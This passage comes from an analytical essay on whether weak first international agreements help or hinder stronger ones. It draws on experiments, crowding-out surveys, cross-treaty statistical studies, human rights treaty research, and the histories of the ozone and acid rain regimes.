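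With most grave shared dangers, a country can gain by leaving the work to others. A partner's good behaviour at low stakes is then weaker evidence of how it will behave at high stakes, because the temptation to cheat grows with the stakes. The economists Andreoni and Samuelson tested starting small in a two-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting. Players did best when the smaller stake came first, but they still cooperated little once the stake was high. Small steps can also be the wrong way to restore cooperation that has broken down. Offerman and van der Veen found that a large subsidy revived contributions better when it was introduced all at once than gradually.

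Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, used a game modelled on the Paris Agreement in which players were tempted to hold back. The players were 195 German university students in groups of five. Each had 5 cheap chips worth 10 cents each and 15 expensive chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or put them into a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each player 5 cents. If the pool held 50 chips or fewer, a "catastrophe" cost every player €20. Above 50, the risk of catastrophe fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Since the group had only 25 cheap chips, it could not reduce the risk without using expensive ones.

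Suppose the pool already holds 60 chips and a player is deciding whether to add an expensive one, which costs her €1. The chip would pay each player 5 cents and lower the risk of losing €20 by two percentage points, which is worth another 40 cents to each. She would get back only 45 cents for her euro, so it is in her interest to keep the chip, even though the group as a whole would get €2.25 if she contributed it.

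The players first chose a group target, then made non-binding pledges, and then contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another on the German school scale and saw the average grades, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

Grading raised what players promised more reliably than what they gave. When grades came after the pledges or at the end, players proposed group targets about 13 chips above the average of 79 without grades. Pledges also rose. Contributions rose most when grades came at the end, by 19 percent, but this increase was not quite statistically significant. The other two graded versions had no significant effect on contributions. In all four versions, players pledged less than their target required and gave less than they pledged.

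If the 19 percent is real, it would be worth having, because it lowered the average risk of catastrophe from 84 to 62 percent. But each version had only about ten groups, so nobody can be confident that the 19 percent is real.

Early contributions distinguished the successful groups better than pledges did. Barrett and Dannenberg found that all the groups that contributed a lot had made high pledges, but so had some that contributed little. At the first stage, members put in an average of 12.6 chips each in the eleven groups that gave at least 75 in total, compared with 5.8 in the six groups that gave 50 or fewer. When one or two members gave very little early on, the group almost always did badly, partly because the others then cut back.

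Pledges had some advantages in this experiment that they lack in real negotiations. There were only five players, everyone could see every contribution, and all the pledges were in the same units. Other conditions made it harder for pledges to work. The players were anonymous, so a bad grade couldn't hurt their reputations afterward. They also played for real only once, so the experiment doesn't test the Paris Agreement's ratchet, which depends on repeated rounds. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review harmed cooperation, and they recommend adding other kinds of agreement to Paris rather than replacing it.

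A laboratory test of Harstad's model of pledge and review was somewhat more encouraging. In that model, pledges take effect only if every player approves the whole set. The economists who ran it concluded that this rule can help people who are willing to cooperate if others do, because they can find out how cooperative their partners are without risk. Countries don't have this protection under the Paris Agreement, because their pledges stand whatever the others offer.

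### Whether a weak measure lowers support for a strong one

In all these games, the players who take the small step also decide on the next one, but Gardiner's worry is about a wider public. When a weak measure lowers support for a strong one, researchers call it crowding out. They have looked for it mostly in domestic environmental policy.

Companies that expect strict regulation sometimes adopt milder rules of their own first. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether this reduces support for strict regulation among voters, environmental activists and government officials. According to Malhotra's (2019) summary for general readers, participants first gave their views on a strict law, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink. They then heard that either half the companies in the industry or all of them would use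 packaging with 30 or 70 percent recycled content, and gave their views on the law again.

Modest voluntary rules reduced the demand for strict regulation in all three groups of people, and the number of companies taking part mattered more than how much they did. Malhotra and his colleagues also simulated the political contest that would follow. Supporters of regulation won in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when every company adopted weak rules, and 4 percent when every company adopted demanding rules.

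If people react to treaties in the same way, this result weakens the case for incrementalism, because the broad, undemanding agreements that incrementalists favor resemble the weak rules that every company adopted. People can see that something is missing when only half of an industry takes part, but they may find it harder to see what is missing from a treaty that 190 countries have signed.

Behavioural researchers in the United States found a similar effect when they offered people a choice of climate policies. The strong policy was a carbon tax, and the weak one was a "nudge", a measure that steers people without compelling them. This nudge would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. In a survey of 201 people, 70 percent would have introduced the tax when it was the only policy on offer, but only 55 percent would have done so when the nudge was also available,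 even though they could choose both. In a larger survey that emphasised the tax's costs, adding the nudge reduced support for the tax from 45 to 26 percent. Adding a nudge to save for retirement didn't reduce support for the tax, so people weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once.

The effect also appeared among people with policy expertise. The researchers surveyed 641 graduates of a school of public policy, more than half of whom had worked in jobs that influenced policy. Of those who considered the tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first. But in two versions of an earlier survey of 800 people, support fell by only about eight percentage points, which chance could explain. All the decisions in these surveys were also hypothetical.

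The comparison with a tax also assumes that the tax could have passed. Raimi (2022) notes that attempts to expand traditional climate policies had stalled in the United States. If a strong policy has no chance of passing, a weak one can reduce support for it without changing the outcome.

People's own efforts may have the same effect as a weak government policy. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the Japanese government asked people to save electricity. Seth Werfel used this campaign for survey experiments with more than 14,000 people, which he reported in *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017). The main survey went to about 12,000 people roughly four years after the campaign, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Half of them ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken.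 Those who did were about 13 percent less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among people who had done more.

Werfel thinks people who had listed their efforts felt they had done enough. Stanford University's own account, *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017), reports further results, some of which fit this explanation better than others. A checklist with just one very easy action had no effect, which suggests that people aren't reassured by something obviously trivial. But people who ticked a box agreeing that recycling was important also became 15 percent less likely to support the tax, which fits less well because expressing an opinion isn't progress. A separate test of whether feeling virtuous was the cause was inconclusive.

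Werfel randomly assigned people to report what they had already done, not to do it, so the experiment shows the effect of a reminder. *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support* (2022) found the same pattern in agriculture. It prompted people to think about cheap measures before asking them about national climate policy.

### A failed replication, and what removes the effect

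Other researchers have found much less crowding out. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two preregistered experiments with more than 2,800 people chosen to resemble the American population. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste had no significant effect on participants' support for laws requiring deposits on bottles. It improved their opinion of the company's morals, but didn't make them more likely to follow its advice for or against the law.

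Kim and her colleagues designed their second experiment to make crowding out as likely as possible. They chose insecticides that harm bees because few people have firm opinions on the issue and Malhotra and his colleagues had found their largest effect there. After reading about Walmart's voluntary efforts, people's support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Kim and her colleagues also repeated the earlier test in which a whole industry acts. They found no effect in the full sample, but support fell by less than 2 points among people who passed a check that the experiment had worked on them as intended.

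This is the most direct evidence against a large effect. The Coca-Cola and Walmart results might be small because one company's promise leaves the rest of the industry untouched, but that can't explain the weak result for a whole industry. Malhotra's simulations look more dramatic partly because they count who wins, and a shift of a few points can change the winner only when the two sides are almost level.

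The Walmart experiment also suggests why the average effect might be small. People who read about the company's efforts were more likely to think that somebody was already fixing the problem, which was associated with lower support for a law. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the law, which was associated with higher support. A weak treaty could have both effects. Voters might relax because leaders have acted, or they might decide that a government they had thought unwilling to sign anything could accept a stronger agreement. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who signs and what they say when they sign.

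Telling people how little the weak measure achieves seems to restore support for the stronger one. In the last of the American experiments on nudges, 70 percent supported the carbon tax when they considered it first, and 60 percent when they considered the nudge first. Support for the tax rose to 72 percent when people learned before choosing that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, and to 73 percent when they learned instead that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither piece of information significantly reduced support for the nudge.

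Without such a correction, people generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax. But this misjudgement was only part of the cause, because even people who knew the tax was more effective supported it less when the nudge was available. The researchers suspect that people want to believe in a painless solution, and that a plain correction when they are deciding makes this difficult.

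The remedy is easy to apply, but the leaders who sign a weak agreement have the least reason to use it, because they would have to announce a success and explain in the same speech that it changes very little. Scientists or campaigners could explain this instead, but the public would then hear their warning alongside the leaders' praise, whereas people in the experiment heard only the correction.

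### From respondents to governments

The players in the Beijing experiment earned about three dollars each, and the American surveys on nudges took around five minutes. Governments negotiating a treaty have far more to lose and far longer to think, which could make small steps either more or less useful. They can talk to one another, which the Beijing and Weber experiments did not allow, and they can write inspections into a treaty so that newcomers see how members have behaved. But they can also walk out, and they have years to look for ways to cheat.

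Public opinion affects treaties only indirectly. A government may ignore a fall in support for a measure that few voters cared about, or use that fall as an excuse for a decision it had already made. The effect that Malhotra and his colleagues found among officials is only slightly better evidence of what happens to treaties, because an official answering a survey gives a personal opinion and doesn't have to defend it to a minister, a parliament or an industry.

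The surveys are also weak evidence about how long complacency lasts. Werfel's respondents had all lived through the same energy-saving campaign, and those who received no checklist supported the tax more than those who did. A past effort may therefore reassure people mainly when someone reminds them of it. If treaties work the same way, one that nobody mentions for years might have little effect on voters. Well-publicised annual summits might keep renewing the impression that leaders have the problem under control, but they would also give campaigners a yearly chance to point out that leaders don't.

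Officials who have spent ten years on an agreement may resist replacing it, even if they know it achieves little, because their jobs, budgets and working relationships depend on it. Nobody in these experiments had worked on the weak measure long enough to develop such interests.

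## Statistical studies of many treaties

Political scientists have used historical records to code hundreds of treaties by what they require, who joined and what happened afterwards. These records go back far enough to show effects that may take years, such as officials becoming attached to a weak agreement or governments finding ways around it. Most of this work is on environmental treaties, which are numerous and vary a great deal in strength.

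### Depth and enforcement

The tariff model of Downs and his co-authors implies that deeper agreements, which require more of governments, need stronger enforcement. To find out whether deeper agreements have it, Downs and two colleagues examined fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten referred to specific sanctions, fines or enforcement through domestic law. The researchers scored each agreement for enforcement and for depth. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

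The relationship is strong, but their measure of depth makes it hard to interpret. They used published accounts to score each agreement by how much its members' conduct had changed since they signed it. This measures what the agreement achieved, whereas depth usually means what its text requires. A demanding treaty that failed because nobody enforced it would get a low score. The correlation could therefore arise because enforcement makes treaties work, even if governments were no more likely to include enforcement in demanding treaties than in undemanding ones. The method also attributes every later change in conduct to the treaty, whatever caused it. Downs calls the measure "admittedly crude".

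Both interpretations suggest that a shallow agreement is unlikely to deepen successfully without enforcement. Governments will either refuse deeper duties until they can enforce them, or accept them and then often fail to carry them out. Downs gives examples of the second outcome. Eleven international fisheries commissions issued a long series of ambitious agreements with weak enforcement, and compliance was often poor. Under the old trade system, in which the losing side could veto a ruling, the United States broke the rules by restricting sugar imports, and Japan did so by restricting beef and citrus imports.

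In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed 224 studies of treaties in many policy fields and pooled the results of the 82 best. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other fields, enforcement was the only design feature that seemed able to make treaties more effective. But trade treaties may work because exporters want what the treaties require, and governments may accept enforcement most readily when they already mean to comply. Hoffman and his colleagues also judged treaties by their own aims, so a weak treaty that achieved nothing directly but led to a strong successor would count as a failure.

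### Starting broad or starting small

Defenders of weak first agreements can accept all this and say that enforcement should come later. Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, describes a "standard model" of environmental treaty-making in which governments set commitments first and put off the question of enforcement. He argues that the evidence for this model is misleading and doesn't apply to global warming.

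Downs and his colleagues tested a version of the standard model on the same fifty agreements. Fourteen followed all four transformationalist rules for a broad, undemanding treaty when governments signed them. Seven others began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. On the researchers' scale, the median agreement that started small was 53 percent deeper than the median agreement that started broad, and nearly a third of the broad ones appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of members, which matters because a few like-minded states can usually agree on more than a large group can. The agreements that started small had also increased their membership by an average of 308 percent. Downs, Danish and Barsoom developed the argument in a 2000 article on the transformational model, subtitled "Triumph of Hope or Experience?"

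The growth in membership is good evidence against the claim that strict terms permanently deter other states from joining. It is less impressive than it sounds, though, because small agreements have more room to grow in percentage terms. An agreement that goes from 5 members to 20 has grown by 300 percent, but one that starts with 100 can't double because there are fewer than 200 countries.

The difference in depth is weaker evidence about whether shallow agreements deepen. The seven strict agreements probably required more from the start, so they could have achieved more without either type deepening. Testing the stepping-stone claim would require measuring each agreement's depth at the start and again many years later. Seven agreements is also a very small sample, and all seven had both few members and strong enforcement, so the comparison can't show which of the two mattered. Governments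 may have chosen this design for problems that a few states could largely solve on their own.

Another defence of shallow agreements is that strict terms would drive states away. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013), Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues tested this on 211 environmental treaties and protocols open to every country. They recorded whether each text included certain features and counted how many countries had ratified it by 2006, allowing for how long it had been open.

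| Feature of the treaty | Difference in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | 30% fewer |
| Monitoring | no clear difference |
| Enforcement | no clear difference |
| Procedure for settling disputes | 29% more |
| Assistance for all members | 79% more |
| Assistance for developing countries | 648% more |

By these figures, a treaty that would attract 100 ratifications without targets would attract about 70 with them, a real loss but one that may be worth accepting. Bernauer and his colleagues conclude that governments "do not necessarily need to water down global treaties" to get more countries to join. If they are right, diplomats tend to overestimate how much a weak text helps to attract countries, which is one of the main reasons for starting with one.

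The last figure in the table is a reason not to read these results as effects. If assistance multiplied ratifications by seven and a half, adding it to a treaty with 30 members would bring the total to more than 220, but the world has fewer than 200 countries. More likely, governments offer assistance mostly in treaties that they want every country to join and that most countries would have joined anyway. The result for enforcement has a similar problem. The researchers recorded only whether a treaty had any enforcement provisions, and they say they can't rule out that most of these are "little more than nominal". Countries may ratify a treaty with enforcement provisions because they don't expect anyone to use them.

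A count of ratifications also gives every country equal weight. If a climate treaty loses 30 percent of its possible members, those countries might be sixty small states that emit very little, or they might include the United States and China.

### Which treaties grow

Morin, Laurens and colleagues (2025), in *Using trade provisions to make environmental agreements more dynamic*, looked for features that help a treaty grow after governments have signed it. According to the conference draft, they counted how many times each of 647 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015 had been amended and how many countries had joined after it took effect. The numbers vary widely. Parties to the 1973 agreement on polar bears have never amended it, while the Montreal Protocol has gained 151 members since it took effect.

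Morin and his colleagues expected agreements that restrict trade to grow more than others. Such restrictions can enrich firms that sell cleaner products, and those firms then lobby for stricter rules, much as in Urpelainen's account of small wins. Trade restrictions can also shut out firms in countries that have not joined. The Atlantic tuna convention, for example, restricts imports of tuna caught by ships registered in non-member countries. The penalised shipowners pressed their governments to join, and several countries, including Belize, Honduras and Panama, reformed their fishing practices and joined.

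The figures fit this expectation. Each additional type of trade restriction in an agreement is associated with about 23 percent more amendments and 15 percent more new members. Provisions that encourage trade have no clear relationship with either. The pattern holds after accounting for the agreement's age and subject or for the wealth of its original members. However, trade restrictions are associated with more amendments only in agreements with a formal amendment procedure, which drafters could easily include in a first agreement.

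An amendment doesn't necessarily make an agreement deeper. The researchers read a random sample of 183 amendments and judged that 90 percent clearly or probably improved environmental protection or the institutions behind it, but they didn't measure by how much. They count the 1946 whaling convention, with 70 amendments and 79 new members, as an example of successful growth. Yet for roughly its first two decades, members constantly revised the rules while setting quotas so high that whale populations collapsed.

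Morin and his colleagues also treat each protocol as a separate treaty, so they don't count the Montreal Protocol as growth of the Vienna Convention, even though framework conventions are supposed to grow mainly through protocols. They account for depth by counting the words in each agreement, but a long agreement may require very little of its parties.

Governments may also restrict trade in agreements that they already intend to expand, so the restrictions may not be what causes the expansion. Parties to the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species meant from the beginning to add species, and have amended it or its lists 22 times to do so. For someone designing a modest first agreement, the result still suggests including at least one rule that changes what firms want, but it doesn't show that an agreement without such a rule will grow.

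### Whether soft goals change conduct

Many first agreements set an ambitious goal but do not oblige anyone to reach it. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) examined whether such goals affect what governments do. They collected 696 environmental agreements on 73 issues and found 204 with a specific goal that went well beyond existing policy. In 111 of these, governments had also set binding targets for the same purpose, so any effect might come from the targets. The other 93 relied on aspiration alone and belonged to 18 regime complexes. Benveniste and her colleagues excluded ten complexes that dealt with small or local problems and traced the history of the remaining eight.

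For each one, they asked whether governments had adopted costly policies that moved toward the goal, and then whether they would have done so anyway. They found little sign of such policies in five of the eight: fisheries, plant pests, desertification, smoke haze in South-East Asia, and climate change before the Paris Agreement. Indonesia, the most important country in the haze problem, didn't ratify the 2002 haze agreement until 2014, and the members didn't open the coordination centre it required until 2023.

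Governments acted on oil pollution from ships, and tanker owners installed expensive equipment to reduce it, but this came after the United States had threatened to require the equipment on every tanker entering its ports. Negotiators hardly mentioned the goal when they discussed technical standards. The two remaining cases are acid rain in Europe, where Benveniste and her colleagues think the goal had at most a marginal effect, and the ozone layer, where they think an effect is possible but can't prove it. In both cases, a large coalition of governments and campaigners already wanted action, and the goal may have strengthened that coalition.

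*The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* gives a similar impression of what has happened since the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Governments signed conventions there on climate change and biodiversity and adopted principles on forests. They also agreed to negotiate a convention on desertification, which they signed in 1994. Sprinz (2026) observes that more than thirty years after the summit, none of the four problems appears "resolved". This is evidence that the agreements have been inadequate, though the problems might have been just as bad without them.

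Two possible successes out of eight is a poor record, especially since Benveniste and her colleagues counted any effect they couldn't rule out. But they tested the goals, not the agreements as a whole. A weak agreement may also set up a network of monitoring stations or a yearly meeting of ministers, which could matter even if everyone ignores the goal. Most of the eight goals are also vaguer than the researchers' own definition seems to require. Only the climate goal includes a number. The ozone goal was to protect health and the environment from harm caused by changes to the ozone layer, which is so general that campaigners can hold a government to very little.

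The Paris goal of 1.5°C is more precise, and the evidence for it is somewhat better. When governments adopted it, they asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, to report on what 1.5°C of warming would mean. The 2018 report received far more public attention than the panel's work usually does. Companies and large economies then announced plans to reach net zero emissions by mid-century, and the youth climate movement used the figure throughout its campaigns. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights referred to the figure repeatedly in its ruling against Switzerland's climate policy.

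Benveniste and her colleagues think this may be the most compelling evidence so far that a soft goal can affect policy, but they remain sceptical because many of the same people were already pressing for action. The episode is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that an ambitious promise always makes the public complacent. Some people became more active because their governments were plainly not keeping their promise.

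### Empty promises on human rights

Nearly every government's human rights behavior is rated each year, whether or not the government has ratified the human rights treaties. Environmental treaties mostly lack such ratings. Human rights treaties aren't shallow on paper, since a government that tortures prisoners would have to change a great deal to comply. But they have little enforcement, so a repressive government can join without expecting to change anything.

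In 2002 the legal scholar Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. She found that governments which had ratified treaties often failed to comply, and that ratification was sometimes associated with worse conduct than otherwise expected. Her explanation, close to Gardiner's, was that hardly anyone monitors or enforces these treaties, so a government can ratify one to show that it supports human rights, which may reduce the pressure on it to improve. However, Hathaway inferred this fall in pressure from her data on what governments did.

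In 2005, Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a more mixed conclusion from a study of government repression between 1976 and 1999. They found that governments often ratified treaties for show, and that some became more repressive afterwards. But governments tended to behave better when their citizens had more links with international campaign groups. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued that the treaties had helped indirectly, by adding to those groups' legitimacy.

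Beth Simmons was more optimistic in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She argued that averaging across all countries hides where treaties matter. Stable democracies have little to change, and a secure dictatorship can ignore what it has signed. In countries between these extremes, ratification can put an issue on the government's agenda, give lawyers grounds to sue and encourage people to organise. Simmons found the clearest improvements there, including less torture after governments ratified the convention against it. She tried to allow for the reasons governments ratify, but countries in transition are changing in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to a treaty.

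Part of the disagreement may come from the ratings. In 2014 Christopher Fariss argued that monitors such as Amnesty International and the US State Department had become stricter over the years, looking harder for abuses and counting more acts as abuse. A country's rating could therefore stay the same even if it committed fewer abuses. After Fariss corrected for this, governments that had ratified the torture convention had better records than those that had not. This result weakens the claim that empty promises make conduct worse, although it doesn't show that ratification caused the better records.

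Simmons's explanation depends on people inside the country who would gain if the government complied, and who can go to court or protest when it doesn't. Prisoners have families and lawyers who can act for them, but people who will be born in 2100 don't yet, and foreigners who live downwind of a power station have no vote in the country that runs it. Her results are therefore more encouraging for weak agreements on dangers that already harm a government's own citizens than for those on the dangers Gardiner has in mind.

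### Treaties that nobody signed

Gardiner's complaint is about the strong treaty that governments would have signed if they had not settled for a weak one. Because that treaty was never signed, no dataset can include it. Suppose governments sign shallow treaties on ten problems and then do nothing more, but would have reached strong agreements on four of them without the shallow treaties. A researcher would find ten treaties with good compliance and perhaps some small benefits, but could not tell from the data that four strong agreements had been lost.

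Several of the researchers acknowledge this gap. Bernauer and his colleagues say negotiations on the hardest problems may never produce a treaty. Benveniste and her colleagues leave out problems on which governments reached no agreement, and say attributing a regime's failure to its goal would be "beyond the scope" of their study.

A better study would start from a list of problems instead of a list of treaties. Researchers might take every cross-border danger that a recognised scientific body had identified by a certain date, whatever governments did about it later. For each one, they would record whether governments began with a weak agreement, a strong one or none, and how expensive the problem looked at the time. They would then measure how many years passed before an adequate agreement came into force, including problems that still don't have one. This would cover the cases that a list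 of treaties leaves out. It would not fully remove the selection effect, because governments might begin with weak agreements on the problems that were hardest in ways the researchers hadn't recorded.

Close calls could help with that, because governments sometimes adopt or lose a weak agreement for reasons that have little to do with how hard the problem is. An election might remove an important minister during the last week of talks, or a treaty might fall one ratification short of the number it needs to take effect. If researchers could find enough of these cases, they could compare what happened next with and without a weak agreement, almost as if the agreements had been assigned at random.

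Researchers could also measure the pressure for a strong agreement directly, without waiting decades for the outcome. Negotiating records often show which governments supported a particular strong proposal. Researchers could count those governments before and after a weak agreement, and do the same for similar proposals on problems where governments signed nothing. If support fell more where governments had signed, that would be evidence of crowding out. Records of parliamentary debates and the budgets of campaign groups could show whether domestic pressure followed the same pattern.

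All of these designs would have too few cases. Benveniste and her colleagues counted 73 environmental issues. Suppose governments had begun with a weak agreement on half of them, and that about half of all such issues get an adequate agreement within twenty years. By the usual statistical standard, a difference of less than about 23 percentage points between the two groups' shares of adequate agreements could then be due to chance. But in the earlier numerical example, a fall of only two percentage points in the chance of an adequate agreement cancelled the weak deal's direct benefit. Researchers would need roughly 5,000 issues in each group to detect an effect that small.

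## Cases where strong rules followed: ozone, acid rain and trade

There will never be thousands of treaties to compare, but a well-documented case can show what each agreement required, who resisted it and what changed before the next one. Defenders of weak first agreements usually cite the ozone layer, as DeSombre did in her reply to pessimism about Kyoto, and some add acid rain and trade. In all three cases governments accepted much stricter obligations within a few decades, but it is less clear how much of this resulted from the first agreements.

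### Ozone: from no cuts to a phase-out

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The Vienna Convention, adopted in 1985, didn't require countries to use less of them. The later Montreal Protocol required cuts in CFCs, and governments have tightened it many times since. The table lists the main duties of industrial countries.

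| Year | Agreement | Main duties of industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | No cuts |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Hold CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989, cut them by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998; hold halons at 1986 levels from 1992 |
| 1990 | London | End CFCs and halons by 2000; pay into a fund for developing countries |
| 1992 | Copenhagen | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; begin to limit HCFCs |
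| 1997 | Montreal | End methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005 |
| 2016 | Kigali | Cut HFCs by 85% by 2036 |

Halons are fire-fighting chemicals. HCFCs do less damage to ozone than CFCs, and firms adopted them as a temporary substitute. HFCs don't destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases.

The 1987 treaty made further cuts easier to adopt than most treaties do. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* reproduces its control measures, under which the 50 percent cut would happen unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Parties could also deepen the cuts in any listed chemical through a procedure called adjustment. If they couldn't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority accounting for at least half of consumption could bind every party, including those that voted against the change. The decision would normally take effect six months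 after the parties received formal notice. This is close to the opposite of the near-unanimity that Downs criticised. The parties have always adjusted the treaty by consensus, but a reluctant government knew that the others could outvote it.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment therefore doesn't yet bind every party. In November 2026, 176 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

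The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Within a year after it took effect, members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined, and the treaty provided for later bans on products containing them. A country that hoped to sell refrigerators abroad therefore had a commercial reason to join. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could increase their use for ten years before starting cuts. This did not satisfy China and India, which joined only after the London meeting created the fund, initially worth $240 million.

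Firms had replaced the banned chemicals with HFCs, and by 2016 the use of HFCs was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year. Governments agreed that year to control them through the Kigali Amendment, after seven years of negotiation. HFCs don't harm ozone, so governments had to justify controlling them under an ozone treaty. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) explains that they relied on the Vienna Convention's general duty to protect people and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. A vague sentence from 1985 therefore provided the legal basis for a demanding rule in 2016. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year.

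Countries have now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. If present policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The Antarctic hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to this recovery. The hole was unusually small in 2025 but the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring in 2026. The American weather and ocean agency, NOAA (2026), attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually powerful ring of winds around the pole. One scientist who tracks the hole estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

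One part of the treaty has stayed weak. Its limits don't apply to chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because experts in the 1990s thought that only 0.5 percent of these would leak and that their use would decline. In *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that 3.6 percent typically leaks and find that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Unless governments act, the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

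In 1990 the parties urged one another to minimise these leaks, but 36 years later they still have no binding limit. They have repeatedly tightened the numerical limits on other uses since then. This shows that a voluntary request can go decades without becoming binding, even under a very successful environmental treaty. The contrast with other uses isn't a clean comparison of voluntary and binding duties, though, because governments had little reason to revisit the exemption while they believed the leaks were tiny.

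### Why governments agreed to cuts in 1987

The Vienna Convention may have helped produce the Montreal Protocol by giving governments a place to meet and a shared statement of the problem. It probably didn't take the place of a stronger treaty, because the two sides were deadlocked before Vienna. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to restrict CFCs in aerosol sprays, the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, and neither side would accept the other's plan. But the convention deserves only modest credit for the protocol. The working group's instructions to keep drafting suggest that the talks would very likely have continued even if governments had postponed the convention.

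Two months after governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. The discovery alarmed the public, but scientists had not agreed on the cause of the loss when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. NASA announced the aircraft measurements that tied the loss to chlorine about two weeks later. The discovery therefore explains the 1990 agreement to phase out CFCs completely better than it explains the partial cuts agreed in 1987, although people often credit it with producing the protocol.

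Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, emphasises what American officials believed the Montreal Protocol would cost. Within the Reagan administration, the budget office opposed strict controls and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) favoured them. The president's economic advisers settled the dispute with an analysis that found much lower costs and much higher benefits than expected. The EPA's figures were similar. It estimated that the United States would gain $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion if every country carried out the protocol, and $1,373 billion at the same cost if it made the cuts alone.

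Most of these benefits came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected more than five million American deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if the world halved its use of CFCs. Sunstein acknowledges that the numbers are open to question and that the agency may have had an interest in making the agreement look desirable. Officials nonetheless believed the projections, which is what mattered for policy.

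On these figures, the treaty may have been shallow for the United States even though it required a 50 percent cut. A government that expected to gain 65 times its costs by acting alone had good reason to act without a treaty. The protocol benefited Americans mainly by committing other countries to cuts, which were worth another $2,202 billion to the United States. For those other countries, the treaty could be much deeper. Britain, which worried about its chemical company ICI, resisted strong action, as did France and Italy. The Americans proposed a 95 percent cut, the Europeans proposed a freeze, and they compromised on 50 percent.

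The development of substitutes also helped. American industry began to drop its opposition in 1986, when companies were making good progress towards safe alternatives. Shahar and Schmidtz think that new technology had made the treaty cheap before governments signed it. But the prospect of a treaty may have helped to create that technology, since companies look for substitutes partly because they expect regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped its research around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when they looked likely again.

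The United States took the lead because it had already acted at home. In response to the first warnings in the 1970s, Americans cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and their government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. American producers had already lost that market, so they had less to lose from a treaty than their European competitors did, and they wanted those competitors to face the same limits. The preamble of the Montreal Protocol mentions the measures that countries had already taken.

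These explanations are compatible, and together they leave little that can be credited to the Vienna Convention. The 1987 protocol is much more likely to have caused what followed. Once it was agreed, companies knew that the market for CFCs would shrink and that any country that stayed out would lose trade, so substitutes became a safer investment. Cuts then proved cheaper than governments had expected, which made a full phase-out easier to accept. Proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole also arrived between 1987 and 1990. It might have led to a phase-out even without the protocol, though probably more slowly if governments had needed to negotiate a new treaty first. The ozone case is therefore good evidence that a substantial but inadequate agreement can lead to an adequate one, but weak evidence that an agreement without any cuts can do so.

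### Acid rain: a flat cut, then targets based on the damage

Sulphur from power stations can travel hundreds of miles before it falls as acid rain. In 1979, European governments, the United States and Canada signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution. They promised to try to limit air pollution but accepted no targets. Their first protocol, in 1984, only shared out the cost of monitoring. In the second, signed at Helsinki in 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Protocols on nitrogen oxides and on volatile organic compounds, which help form smog, followed in 1988 and 1991.

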